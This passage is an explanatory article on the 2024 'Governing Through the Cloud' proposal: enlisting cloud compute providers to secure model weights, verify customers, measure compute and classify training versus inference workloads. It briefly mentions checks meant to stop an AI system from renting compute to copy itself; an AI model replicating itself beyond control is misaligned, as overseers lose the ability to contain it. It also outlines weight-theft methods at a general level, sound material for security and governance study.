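# Compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation: the "Governing Through the Cloud" proposal

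## What the 2024 report proposes and why it turns to compute providers

A compute provider is a firm that supplies large amounts of computing power, or compute, for AI, either to outside customers or to its own AI teams. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are among the largest. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments enlist such firms to help regulate the most advanced AI systems. Providers would secure those systems, keep records of who uses their hardware, verify what customers do with it, and limit access for customers that break the rules.

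Heim and colleagues published the report on March 13, 2024. The eight authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Oxford, the Harvard Kennedy School and two American think tanks, the Center for a New American Security and the Institute for Progress. They offered a conceptual model and said it was not a "comprehensive policy blueprint ready for implementation". They meant it to complement rules on AI developers. They left the legal side of applying it across borders largely unexplored.

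The proposal depends on how developers get their compute. Training a model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, using a very large dataset. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time. Both training and inference for these models require AI accelerators, which are chips that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Data centers house these chips in servers, and fast networks join the servers into a cluster that can work on a single task.

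Many developers rent a cluster instead of building one. They usually use infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a form of cloud computing in which the customer runs its own software on the provider's machines. The provider allocates servers, monitors their temperature, power draw and network status, and bills for the time. Customers who rent "bare metal" servers control all the software on them, but the provider still controls the network. A provider therefore knows who its customers are, how many chips they rent and for how long, but it does not normally look at their code or data.

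### Self-reporting and the case for an intermediary

Governments learn about frontier AI largely from the companies that develop it. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report large training runs and the results of safety tests but set out no method for checking those reports. Heim and colleagues saw a similar weakness in the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, because neither text had developed practical tools such as random inspections. They expected developers to have growing reasons to obscure unwelcome results, an argument based on incentives rather than on documented cases of false reporting.

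The federal government has continued to rely on developers' own word since the order ended. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that companies' transparency commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for mandatory, independent audits. The signatories were campaigning for legislation, but their description fits what happened at the federal level that month. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump on September 29. Republican senators had meanwhile blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

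A regulator can reach many AI developers through a few compute providers, because few firms can afford to build clusters large enough for frontier models and each provider typically serves several developers. In 2024 a frontier model needed a cluster of tens of thousands of accelerators. Clusters have since grown to hundreds of thousands, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Providers can also sort customers by how much compute they use and leave the great majority alone. Heim and colleagues considered regulation through providers more precise than export controls on chips. An export control takes effect before the chip ships, whereas a provider can adjust each customer's access while the service runs.

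The report assumed that training a large model required chips in one place, but this premise has weakened since 2024. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes training across several sites and cites Microsoft's use of dedicated fiber-optic cable to make distant data centers work on the same model. One provider owns the linked sites in this example and can still see the whole run, which limits the effect on the proposal. A developer that splits a run among rival providers poses a harder problem.

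A regulatory intermediary is a private firm that helps apply rules to the parties it deals with, and governments already rely on many. Airlines must maintain security plans, keep records on passengers, check their identities and deny boarding in certain cases. These duties closely match the four roles that Heim and colleagues propose for compute providers. Banks must keep records, identify their customers and act to stop illicit flows of money. Compute providers already have duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

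There are far fewer providers of frontier-scale compute than there are banks, which should make them easier to supervise. But banks are better suited to the role of intermediary in other ways. A bank can see the amount, sender and recipient of a transfer, while a compute provider can see how hard its chips are working but has to infer what they are computing. The largest compute providers also tend to be AI developers themselves, or close partners of one, so they may have a stake in the activity they are supposed to check.

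### Who counts as a provider

Heim and colleagues define providers as legal entities, so regulation would apply to the company rather than to each building. The main test is whether customers can choose what to run on the hardware. IaaS meets this test, as do some platform services that supply more of the software. Services that only offer ready-made models do not, although Heim and colleagues add that the same roles could be useful if governments wanted to regulate those services too.

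The proposal covers in-house compute. Meta, for instance, mostly uses its data centers for its own work, and it could not avoid the rules by calling that use "internal provision" or by declining to call itself a customer. Without this clause, the proposal would miss a large part of frontier development, since several leading developers own their data centers. In those cases, however, no independent firm stands between the developer and the regulator.

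The proposal is also limited to providers that can support frontier AI and to customers whose workloads, or computing tasks, cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A university group renting a few dozen chips would fall outside it.

### The four roles

The authors judged what providers could do in each role with the technology of early 2024. Their ratings appear below, with one example of each role.

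| Role | Example | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Keep thieves from copying a developer's model weights | Feasible against low-end threats, in a supporting role |
| Record keeping | Trace the compute behind a harmful AI system to the company that rented it | Highly feasible |
| Verification | Check a developer's claim that it trained several small models and not one large, reportable one | Likely feasible for customer identity and type of workload; feasible for amount of compute; not possible for details of code or data without seeing them |
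| Enforcement | Refuse compute for a large training run until the developer shows that it has notified the government | Highly feasible for whole accounts; not possible for particular models without seeing code or data |

"Governing Through the Cloud" gives high feasibility ratings to tasks that providers already do for business reasons, such as metering usage and closing accounts, and lower ratings to tasks that would require them to inspect what a customer is running.

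Record keeping only requires the provider to collect and store information, much of which it needs for billing anyway. Verification requires it to compare that information with what the customer has declared or what a rule requires. Heim and colleagues also distinguish verification from enforcement. A government might order a provider to cut off a customer based on police intelligence the provider never had, and a violation the provider finds might lead to an investigation without the customer losing access.

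Reporting to the government is separate from all four roles. The authors suggest that in many cases a provider should keep its records internally and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. For very large training runs, regulators might require providers to report without being asked. How much a government learns about ordinary customers depends heavily on when it requires reporting, and a country could adopt extensive record keeping with very little reporting.

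### Security

Security is the role customers want, because the provider defends them against outsiders. In the other three roles, it checks on them for a government. Heim and colleagues would extend that protection beyond a model's weights to its architecture, algorithms and training data. They would also protect the running service, because an attack on a widely deployed model could disable many critical services at once.

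The provider and the customer share responsibility for security. The provider guards the building, installs security updates in the firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware), disposes of old equipment safely, isolates customers from one another and operates firewalls. The customer is responsible for what it controls: the data its workloads produce, staff training and access rules. Many providers offer tools for this, such as encrypted storage, but the customer has to use them properly. A provider's firewall does little to protect a model's weights if an employee of the AI company gives away a password that grants access to them.

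"Governing Through the Cloud" judges that a customer that follows good practice and rents from a security-conscious provider is likely to be adequately protected against most opportunistic attackers. It calls the same measures "almost certainly inadequate" against expert, well-funded groups, such as state-backed hackers. The report offers little support for this contrast, but later work helps explain it. IAPS, drawing on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, describes attackers who infer encryption keys from a chip's electromagnetic emissions or power use, tamper with cables or cooling equipment before installation, or copy weights out through the networks that administrators use to manage the machines. Guards and firewalls offer limited protection against such attacks. The size of frontier weights helps defenders, because terabytes of data are hard to move unnoticed.

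Providers have commercial reasons to protect their clients, but a firm that suffers a theft does not bear all the harm, some of which falls on national security and other companies. IAPS therefore expects underinvestment in security. Heim and colleagues make a similar argument based on the public good. They note that US law already requires precautions at data centers holding health or defense data, and suggest enhanced standards for any provider whose infrastructure could be used to train a frontier model.

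Much of the later work uses the five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. The report warned that adequate security would take investment well beyond the default path. According to the speaker in *Security*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 deals with cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is for the priority target of a state's cyber operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

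Since 2024 the gap has narrowed much more in analysis and design than in finished standards or legal duties. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the think tank New America, found that AI data centers still mostly counted as ordinary ones, with no cybersecurity requirements of their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) then compared the most common standards with the needs of frontier training. Many of the standards' controls still apply, but their designers did not have AI training in mind. For example, conventional defenses focus on traffic entering and leaving a data center, while a training cluster generates huge volumes of traffic between its own machines. Checkpoints, the saved states that let an interrupted run resume, are also portable copies of the model. Operators have had to improvise controls or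 treat the facility like any other.

Thiergart and colleagues proposed the most demanding design so far in a March 2026 draft for a nonprofit task force that includes security engineers from frontier labs. Their design would cut the developer's internal network off from the outside world and keep the weights in enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Because the weight files are so large, copying them out would take a long time. The task force wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current chips fall short of the requirements, that hardware security features take years to develop, and that private vetting of staff may not be enough without government help. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) adds a level 5 design for facilities that only run finished models.

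Official guidance is at an earlier stage. In their July 2026 draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson wrote that established standards and guidelines specifically for AI data center security were still lacking. Their draft is meant as groundwork for such guidelines and is voluntary for private firms. It covers the computing environment but leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and personnel to separate work, though a state-backed attacker could exploit any of these.

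The clearest new legal duty falls on developers. As Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Illinois enacted an AI Safety Measures Act in July 2026 that will require large frontier developers to protect their model weights against theft and tampering from January 1, 2027. A company that develops frontier models in its own data centers could be covered as a developer, but the duty does not apply to renting out compute. Federal action on providers has had a different aim. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which it said was meant to prevent customers from getting around export restrictions by using data centers in third countries (BIS, 2026).

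## Identifying customers and keeping records

A provider must know who is renting its hardware before it can keep useful records. Banks call this know your customer (KYC). They check who a client is, who owns it and what risk it poses, and they update the checks while the account is open. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar scheme for compute. One of their reasons was that export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced American chips but not from renting them over the internet. "Governing Through the Cloud", which both helped to write, draws on the scheme for its account of customer identification.

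### When the checks begin

Egan and Heim propose that providers check only customers whose use reaches a set number of computing operations. Providers can work out a customer's total from its bills, because they charge by the hour and know how fast each chip runs. Egan and Heim suggest starting at about the level used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. Only a handful of models would have met that threshold at the time. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a customer spending that much could afford the paperwork.

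The threshold would need regular review. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, though society may also get better at managing the effects of AI, which would be a reason to raise it. A fixed threshold would cover more customers each year, since Egan and Heim expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to 12 months. A compute threshold would also miss dangerous models that need little compute, such as some that raise concerns about biochemical weapons. Egan and Heim left those to other safeguards.

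Compute use adds up over time, so a provider may not know in advance which customers will exceed the threshold. "Governing Through the Cloud" argues that this would rarely matter, because an order of this size involves thousands of scarce chips and tens of millions of dollars, and the customer usually negotiates it with a sales team. For the remaining cases, the provider would set warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold and start the checks before the customer reached it. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much.

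That expectation concerned training, and "Governing Through the Cloud" sets inference aside. But a bill for chip-hours does not show which of the two the chips were used for, and a company that serves a popular model to millions of people could cross the threshold without training anything. Developers' experiments can also bring their total use to two to four times the compute of the training run. A threshold based on a customer's total use therefore catches more companies than one based on individual models. This does little harm if crossing the threshold leads only to an identity check, but it matters more if it triggers a report to the government.

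### Checking the customer and its owners

Under the 2023 scheme, a provider would collect a company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, governing documents, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer. Under US anti-money-laundering rules, a beneficial owner is anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 percent of it. For each owner and key staff member, the provider would record date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identification number. It would then check the information against official registries.

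Egan and Heim expected most companies to have these details on hand, since their banks already ask for them. Customers that hide their owners behind shell companies are harder to identify. Egan and Heim hoped this would become easier under a US rule, due to start in January 2024, that required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so investigators cannot rely on these reports to identify the owners of domestic shell companies. Forgery may also be getting easier. Heim and colleagues noted that websites were already offering AI-generated photos of fake identity documents, and that the same methods might produce fake business papers.

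Some customers would face closer scrutiny. Egan and Heim's list of warning signs includes:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organizations subject to export restrictions
- owners, directors or large data flows linked to a country of concern
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for much more compute than developers typically use for leading models

Several of these signs are weak on their own. For example, many legitimate companies have a director with ties to a foreign research institution. The last sign would apply to any developer about to train the largest model yet, so it works better as early warning of an advance in AI than as evidence of wrongdoing. Under the scheme, the government would define high-risk profiles, and providers would report customers that match them to the government.

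Heim and colleagues think providers may need to carry out "enhanced due diligence", as banks do, when a well-funded buyer is actively hiding its identity. This can include commissioning an intelligence report on the customer or its owners, and is practical only because so few customers would need it. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that each large account belongs to a legitimate legal entity, partly to stop an AI system from renting compute to copy itself.

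The customer would also state in general terms what it wants the compute for and, where relevant, give details of anyone it sublets to. The provider cannot easily confirm the stated purpose without looking at code or data, but it can notice when later usage does not match. For example, a customer might use far more compute than its stated project needs, or say it is deploying a model while its usage looks like training. Before any work begins, the type of cluster the customer orders and how the chips are networked give a first indication of the likely use.

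### What providers know and what customers can fake

Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed several of them to learn what data they hold. They found that customers could mislead a provider about some kinds of data much more easily than others.

| Data | Do providers already collect it? | Can a customer fake or disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details, such as name, billing address, payment card, device and internet (IP) address | Yes | Yes, much of it |
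| Billing records: hardware ordered and hours used | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster measurements, such as power use and traffic between servers | Yes | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
| Server measurements, such as how busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably with a loss of performance |
| Code, training data and training settings | No; providers normally cannot inspect them | Depends on the method of checking, which is still in development |

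A provider's data is most reliable about the hardware and least reliable about the person renting it. A provider can be nearly certain that an account used 10,000 chips for three months and still be wrong about who controls the account. The scheme therefore emphasizes registries and beneficial owners, even though the provider already has a name and a payment card on file.

### What to keep and what to report

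Heim and colleagues give three uses for the records, and each needs different data. Governments could use them to follow the development of AI, for example to see which sectors lack access to compute or how much energy data centers consume. They would need only totals for this, without customers' names. A provider needs verified identities to link compute to real actors. Officials could then check whether a company training a very large model has any license the law requires, or whether a sanctioned organization is behind an account.

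Tracing an AI system after an incident is the most demanding use of these records. If a system causes physical harm or a financial loss, investigators may need to establish who developed it, on what hardware and when, so that a court can assign liability or engineers can find the fault. The provider's records matter most when the developer kept poor ones, which "Governing Through the Cloud" considers especially likely where the use was unlawful. Investigators would need to match a particular customer to particular machines and dates, possibly years after the training run ended.

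How long providers should keep records depends on what the records are for. A short period is enough for statistics, but it could leave investigators without the records they need when a model stays in use for a long time. Longer retention costs more and leaves more sensitive data for someone to steal or misuse. Egan and Heim propose that providers record refusals as well as approvals, which would help investigators trace a buyer that failed one provider's checks and went to another.

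Providers would also need some way to compare records. Criminals avoid bank reports by structuring, or splitting a large transaction into parts that each fall below the reporting limit. After US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began dividing their deposits among accounts and days. An AI developer could similarly divide its work among several providers. Egan and Heim proposed that providers share information to detect this, but antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors. They suggested official guidance or a legal exemption. They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

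The two proposals differ on what providers should report to the government. The 2023 scheme has providers report based on a customer's profile, before the customer has broken any rule. The 2024 report would leave most records with the provider, and suggests as one option that providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Under that option, officials would see much less about law-abiding companies but would depend on the provider's judgment of what is suspicious.

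### Three legal designs

US lawmakers and officials have drafted three versions of these duties. They cover different customers and give different people the job of checking.

| | Federal proposal, January 2024 | California SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Federal chip-export rule, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | US IaaS providers and their resellers | Operators of large computing clusters | Data centers in China or Macau that receive the chips |
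| Which customers | All foreign customers | Foreign and domestic customers | Remote users of the exported chips |
| What triggers the check | Opening an account | Using enough compute to train a very large model | Seeking remote access to the chips |
| How long to keep records | Two years after the account closes or was last used | Seven years | Five years for export records, under general export rules |
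| What the government receives | Annual certifications and reports of large training runs | Records, when the attorney general asks | The exporter's certification and a list of certain remote users |

The federal proposal began as a response to foreign hackers, who were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make IaaS providers verify the identities of their foreign customers. Executive Order 14110 then added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who train large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two requirements in its proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

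Under this proposal, providers would collect names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and would identify beneficial owners using the 25 percent test. They could choose how to verify customers' identities, as long as their methods led to a reasonable belief about who each customer was. The department dropped a requirement to collect national identification numbers because it judged this too burdensome. A provider with a strong program against abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from reporting training runs.

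A provider would have 15 days to report a deal with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a covered model. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the main type of chip and the measures protecting the model's weights. Because the deal itself triggered the duty to report, officials could learn of a training run before it began. A provider would also have to report if a smaller project grew into a covered one. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a provider could not always claim ignorance as a defense.

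The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, and the rule's status since then is unclear. The revoked order was the basis for the training-run reports and the requirements for foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, so the department could still base identity checks on it.

Neither order covered American customers. Executive Order 14110 had required domestic developers to report their own large training runs, and Heim and colleagues argued that providers should keep records on these developers too, so that officials could compare the records with the developers' reports. They thought this would probably require new legislation, because the emergency powers behind the federal proposal apply to dealings with foreign persons.

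California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have closed this gap within the state's jurisdiction. Its duties would have applied when any customer used enough compute to train a covered model, which the bill initially defined as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The cluster's operator would have had to identify the customer, record its business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model, and to repeat the process each time the customer came back for a similar amount of compute. This was close to Egan and Heim's proposal, although the bill did not require checks on beneficial owners. The frontier AI law that California adopted in 2025 places its main duties on developers and has no equivalent clause.

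The third design is part of an export license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. To qualify, the exporter must certify that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The application must state that the data center will manage and limit the computing services it sells, including training and inference, to prevent unauthorized access. The exporter must also list remote users that are located, or have a parent company headquartered, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

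This rule makes KYC a condition of the sale, but a company outside the United States has to carry out the checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications. Checking how a data center in China screens its customers is likely to be harder than inspecting a provider in Virginia. The bureau's main leverage is its power to refuse later shipments.

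### Cost, effectiveness and privacy

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud providers, web hosts and similar firms, asked the Commerce Department to withdraw the 2024 proposal. It argued that a provider can identify its foreign customers only by checking every customer. The proposal supports this point, because it required providers to use reasonable diligence to establish the identity of anyone who claimed to be a US person. The group also objected that the definition of IaaS was loose enough to cover blogging platforms and online storage.

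The department expected each customer check to take 20 minutes and estimated that the rule would cost between about $270,000 and $172 million a year in total. The range was wide because the department did not know whether 25 firms or more than 1,800 would have to comply. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition put the department's estimate at $39 per check and compared it with a survey of global banks, which spent $500 to $4,500 on each review and took between 31 and 210 days. Bank reviews may be more thorough than the proposal required, so the comparison probably overstates the cost, but it still suggests that 20 minutes is too short to uncover a hidden owner.

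Egan and Heim answer the cost objection by proposing to check very few customers. Even a $4,500 review would cost less than 0.01% of a $50 million contract. If the threshold applies to domestic and foreign customers alike, the provider also doesn't have to sort them by nationality. Delay could be a more serious problem than cost, since a developer would not want to wait seven months for a cluster, but the provider could do the review during contract negotiations. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected to a rule covering all foreign customers, so most of its argument about cost does not apply to this narrower scheme.

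The group's argument about effectiveness is harder to dismiss. It cited a 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president and concluded that verifying foreign customers was unlikely to reduce the abuse of American infrastructure and could cause friction with allies. The committee was considering hackers, who need only a few servers for a short time and can easily replace them. A company training a frontier model needs thousands of chips for much longer and cannot move so easily. But a state-backed buyer with that budget can afford a convincing front company. Neither Egan and Heim nor the 2024 report offers evidence on how often KYC would expose one.

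The group also asked the department to let providers rely on customers' own statements about the models they train. This would protect providers from penalties when customers deceive them. But it would also bring back the dependence on self-reporting that intermediaries are meant to reduce, unless providers still had to check the statements against their own usage data.

Foreign privacy law limits both the broad and the narrow schemes. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that its proposal complied with international obligations because the data was either unprotected or covered by an exemption. Heim and colleagues were less confident, because the European Union's top court had already struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. They expected similar challenges if the US government required reports on European customers. They noted that EU privacy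 law protects individuals much more than companies, so the problem is smaller when the customers are large corporations. But a KYC file on a corporation still contains the birth dates and home addresses of its owners and managers.

For customers in allied countries, "Governing Through the Cloud" suggests that the provider report to the customer's own government, which would agree to share some of the information with the United States. The personal data would then stay under local law, but US officials would see only what the ally chose to pass on.

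## Measuring compute use and telling training from inference

A provider bills for chip-hours, but rules on large training runs measure them in operations. The provider therefore has to convert chip-hours into operations, which Heim and colleagues call compute accounting. It also has to work out whether the chips were training a model or doing something else, which they call workload classification. Compute accounting is easier because most of the numbers it needs are already on the bill.

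### Counting operations

The basic estimate multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × peak operations per second per chip × seconds of use × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak performance that a workload achieves. It is well below 100% in large training runs, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The provider knows the other numbers needed to estimate compute use but has to assume a value for utilization.

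Heim and colleagues give an example based on the threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110. They say that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

60,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 7,776,000 × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

This is more than one and a half times the threshold. With the same assumptions, about 38,000 chips would reach 10^26. Heim and colleagues do not show their calculation, but 60,000 chips would be right if utilization were about 22%. A provider that checked only 90-day rentals of 60,000 chips or more would miss customers with 40,000 or 50,000, who could also cross the threshold.

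The number of chips needed also depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so at the same utilization about 19,000 chips would be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites Inflection AI as a developer that trained a large language model at low precision. A provider cannot tell from a customer's bill which format the customer used, so a cautious provider would calculate with the higher speed.

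European regulators already accept estimates of this kind from developers. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), developers can estimate training compute from their hardware use or from the model's architecture, as long as they document the method. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example of each:

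- **Hardware:** a model trained for 370,000 hours of H100 time used 6.5 × 10^23 operations. This implies a utilization of about 49%.
- **Architecture:** a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), used 7.5 × 10^22 operations. This matches a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

A provider cannot normally use the architecture method, because it does not know the size of the model or the dataset. But a regulator could compare a developer's architecture-based figure with the provider's hardware-based one, and ask questions if they were far apart. Some differences would arise even with honest reporting. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, discusses how hard it is to estimate compute for complex architectures and why the methods need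 standardizing.

Billing data gives an upper limit on how much compute a customer could have used, so it is most useful for ruling customers out. If an account's total is below the threshold of 10^26 operations, nobody used that account alone to train a model above it.

### Measuring the hardware directly

Providers can improve on the estimate by measuring what the hardware does. Chips have performance counters that record how many instructions they execute. Traffic between a chip and its memory also indicates how much the chip is calculating. Traffic between servers shows which machines are working together, so the provider can divide a customer's total among separate tasks. Power use is another indicator, but it does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so the provider would have to calibrate the estimate for each type of chip.

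These measurements are harder to get from large developers, the customers who matter most, because they may rent bare metal servers. The provider cannot easily read the performance counters on these servers, although it can still measure power and network traffic. Heim and colleagues also note that detailed monitoring of individual customers is unusual, and that providers would have to explain it in their terms of service.

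"Governing Through the Cloud" recommends recording the rate of compute use as well as the total. A customer that does only part of a training run with one provider may stay below that provider's reporting threshold, but the size of the cluster can still show that the customer is working at the scale of a reportable run.

### Classifying a workload

Training and inference place different demands on a chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) explain in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that a training step has three phases. The model processes some data (the forward pass), then the system calculates how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass) and updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as many operations as inference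 for the same amount of text.

At the scale of a cluster, this leads to several differences that a provider could look for:

| Signal | Large training run | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Chips working on one task | Tens of thousands in 2024 | Usually far fewer for each copy of the model |
| How busy the chips are | Fairly constant | Varies with demand |
| Traffic between servers | Regular patterns that depend on how the developer divided the work | Different patterns, often with less traffic |
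| Traffic with the internet | Little during the run | Continual requests and answers |
| Model weights in memory | Change repeatedly | Stay the same |

Changes to the weights would be the most direct evidence of training, but Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that providers could not yet observe them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates observing them as achievable within about three years. The same paper considers number formats unreliable for telling training from inference, although they can help separate AI from scientific computing.

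Heim and colleagues suggest a four-step process:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. There may be only a few.
2. It runs or simulates known workloads on each configuration and records the measurements. Providers with similar hardware could pool this data.
3. It uses the data to set simple thresholds or to train a machine-learning classifier, and tests the results.
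4. When a customer uses one of these configurations, the provider checks its identity, asks what it is running, and compares the answer with the classifier's result. Staff investigate when the classifier is unsure.

Six commercial providers told the authors that they often use such measurements already to improve their services.

### What the 95% result measured

"Governing Through the Cloud" cites a 2022 study by Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, as evidence that classification can work. Their classifier identified which neural network a job was running with 95% accuracy, using seven measurements from each chip, including its power draw, temperature and memory use. The data came from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster.

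*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which covers 3,430 training jobs from ten families of models, divided into 26 classes. Every labeled job was a training job, so the classifier was not tested on telling training from inference, or AI from other computing. Choosing among 26 networks may be the harder task, but success at it is weak evidence that a classifier could make the distinctions a regulator would need.

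The conditions were also unlike those at a commercial provider. The researchers ran the labeled jobs themselves, using standard models on one cluster of older Nvidia V100 chips. The data included about 19,500 chip records from the 3,430 jobs. Weiss and colleagues do not mention keeping each job's records together when they split the data for training and testing. If records from the same job appeared in both sets, the reported accuracy would be too high.

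Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to real data centers and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. The reason is that reportable training runs are rare. The following illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that the classifier gets 5% of each kind of workload wrong:

| | All large workloads | Only those on frontier-scale clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Workloads checked | 10,000 | 200 |
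| Reportable training runs among them | 10 | 10 |
| Reportable runs flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Other workloads flagged by mistake | 499.5 | 9.5 |
| Share of flags that are false alarms | 98% | 50% |

In the first case, a provider that reported every flag would send the government about 50 false reports for each correct one. Limiting the check to the largest clusters, as in the first of the four steps, helps far more than a modest improvement in the classifier would. Even then, half the flags are wrong, so someone has to investigate each flag before the provider reports a customer.

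### Newer classifiers

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to separate ML training from other workloads, using nine routine measurements that Nvidia chips report once a second. It was 98.2% accurate across 1,404 runs on nine chip models. When they left one chip model out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy was above 99%, which partly addresses the worry that a classifier might not work across varied hardware.

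The classifier wrongly identified about 3% of non-training workloads as training. In the illustration above, this would still mean about 300 false alarms among 10,000 workloads. A provider could require more confidence before flagging a customer, but would then miss more real training runs.

Rahman and Tajdari tested machines with up to eight chips, a tiny fraction of the number in a frontier cluster. They argue that larger runs should be easier to recognize because the traffic between chips gives more evidence. They also tested disguised workloads, and the classifier missed many examples of the hardest kinds when it had not been trained on them. Disguising a frontier-scale run would slow it down, which would be expensive.

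These results also assume that the customer has not altered the measurements. That is reasonable when the provider controls the underlying software, but less so with bare metal servers. A developer that owns the data center controls both the workload and the readings, so a regulator would need tamper-resistant hardware or its own instruments.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested an instrument of this kind, a probe clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. They tested only one chip and small models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters. A regulator would also need physical access to the data center and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

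### When training and inference overlap

Changes in how developers build models may make it harder to tell training from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, the system scores its answers, and training then adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take up much of the computing time. A cluster doing this handles both kinds of work, possibly on different machines. The two 2026 studies do not include reinforcement learning among the ordinary training workloads they describe, so the accuracy of their methods on it is unknown. Regulators would also have to decide whether the operations used to produce answers count toward a training threshold.

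Models can also perform better when they use more compute to answer each question, which weakens the case for watching only training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". *Beyond Training* (2026) examines 20 ways to oversee inference and finds that verification is the main bottleneck in all four governance scenarios it considers. Commercial platforms already have many useful tools, but these offer much less assurance when a capable customer does not cooperate or runs the model on its own hardware.

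These changes affect compute accounting less, because an operation uses the same amount of the provider's computing capacity whatever its purpose. A rule based on a customer's total compute would avoid the need to tell training from inference, though it would cover more companies.

### Splitting a run among providers

Heim and colleagues argue that a developer trying to stay under a threshold by splitting its training run among providers ("structuring") would need more than ten of them. They assume that the threshold is slightly above the compute used for current models and that the next generation needs about ten times as much.

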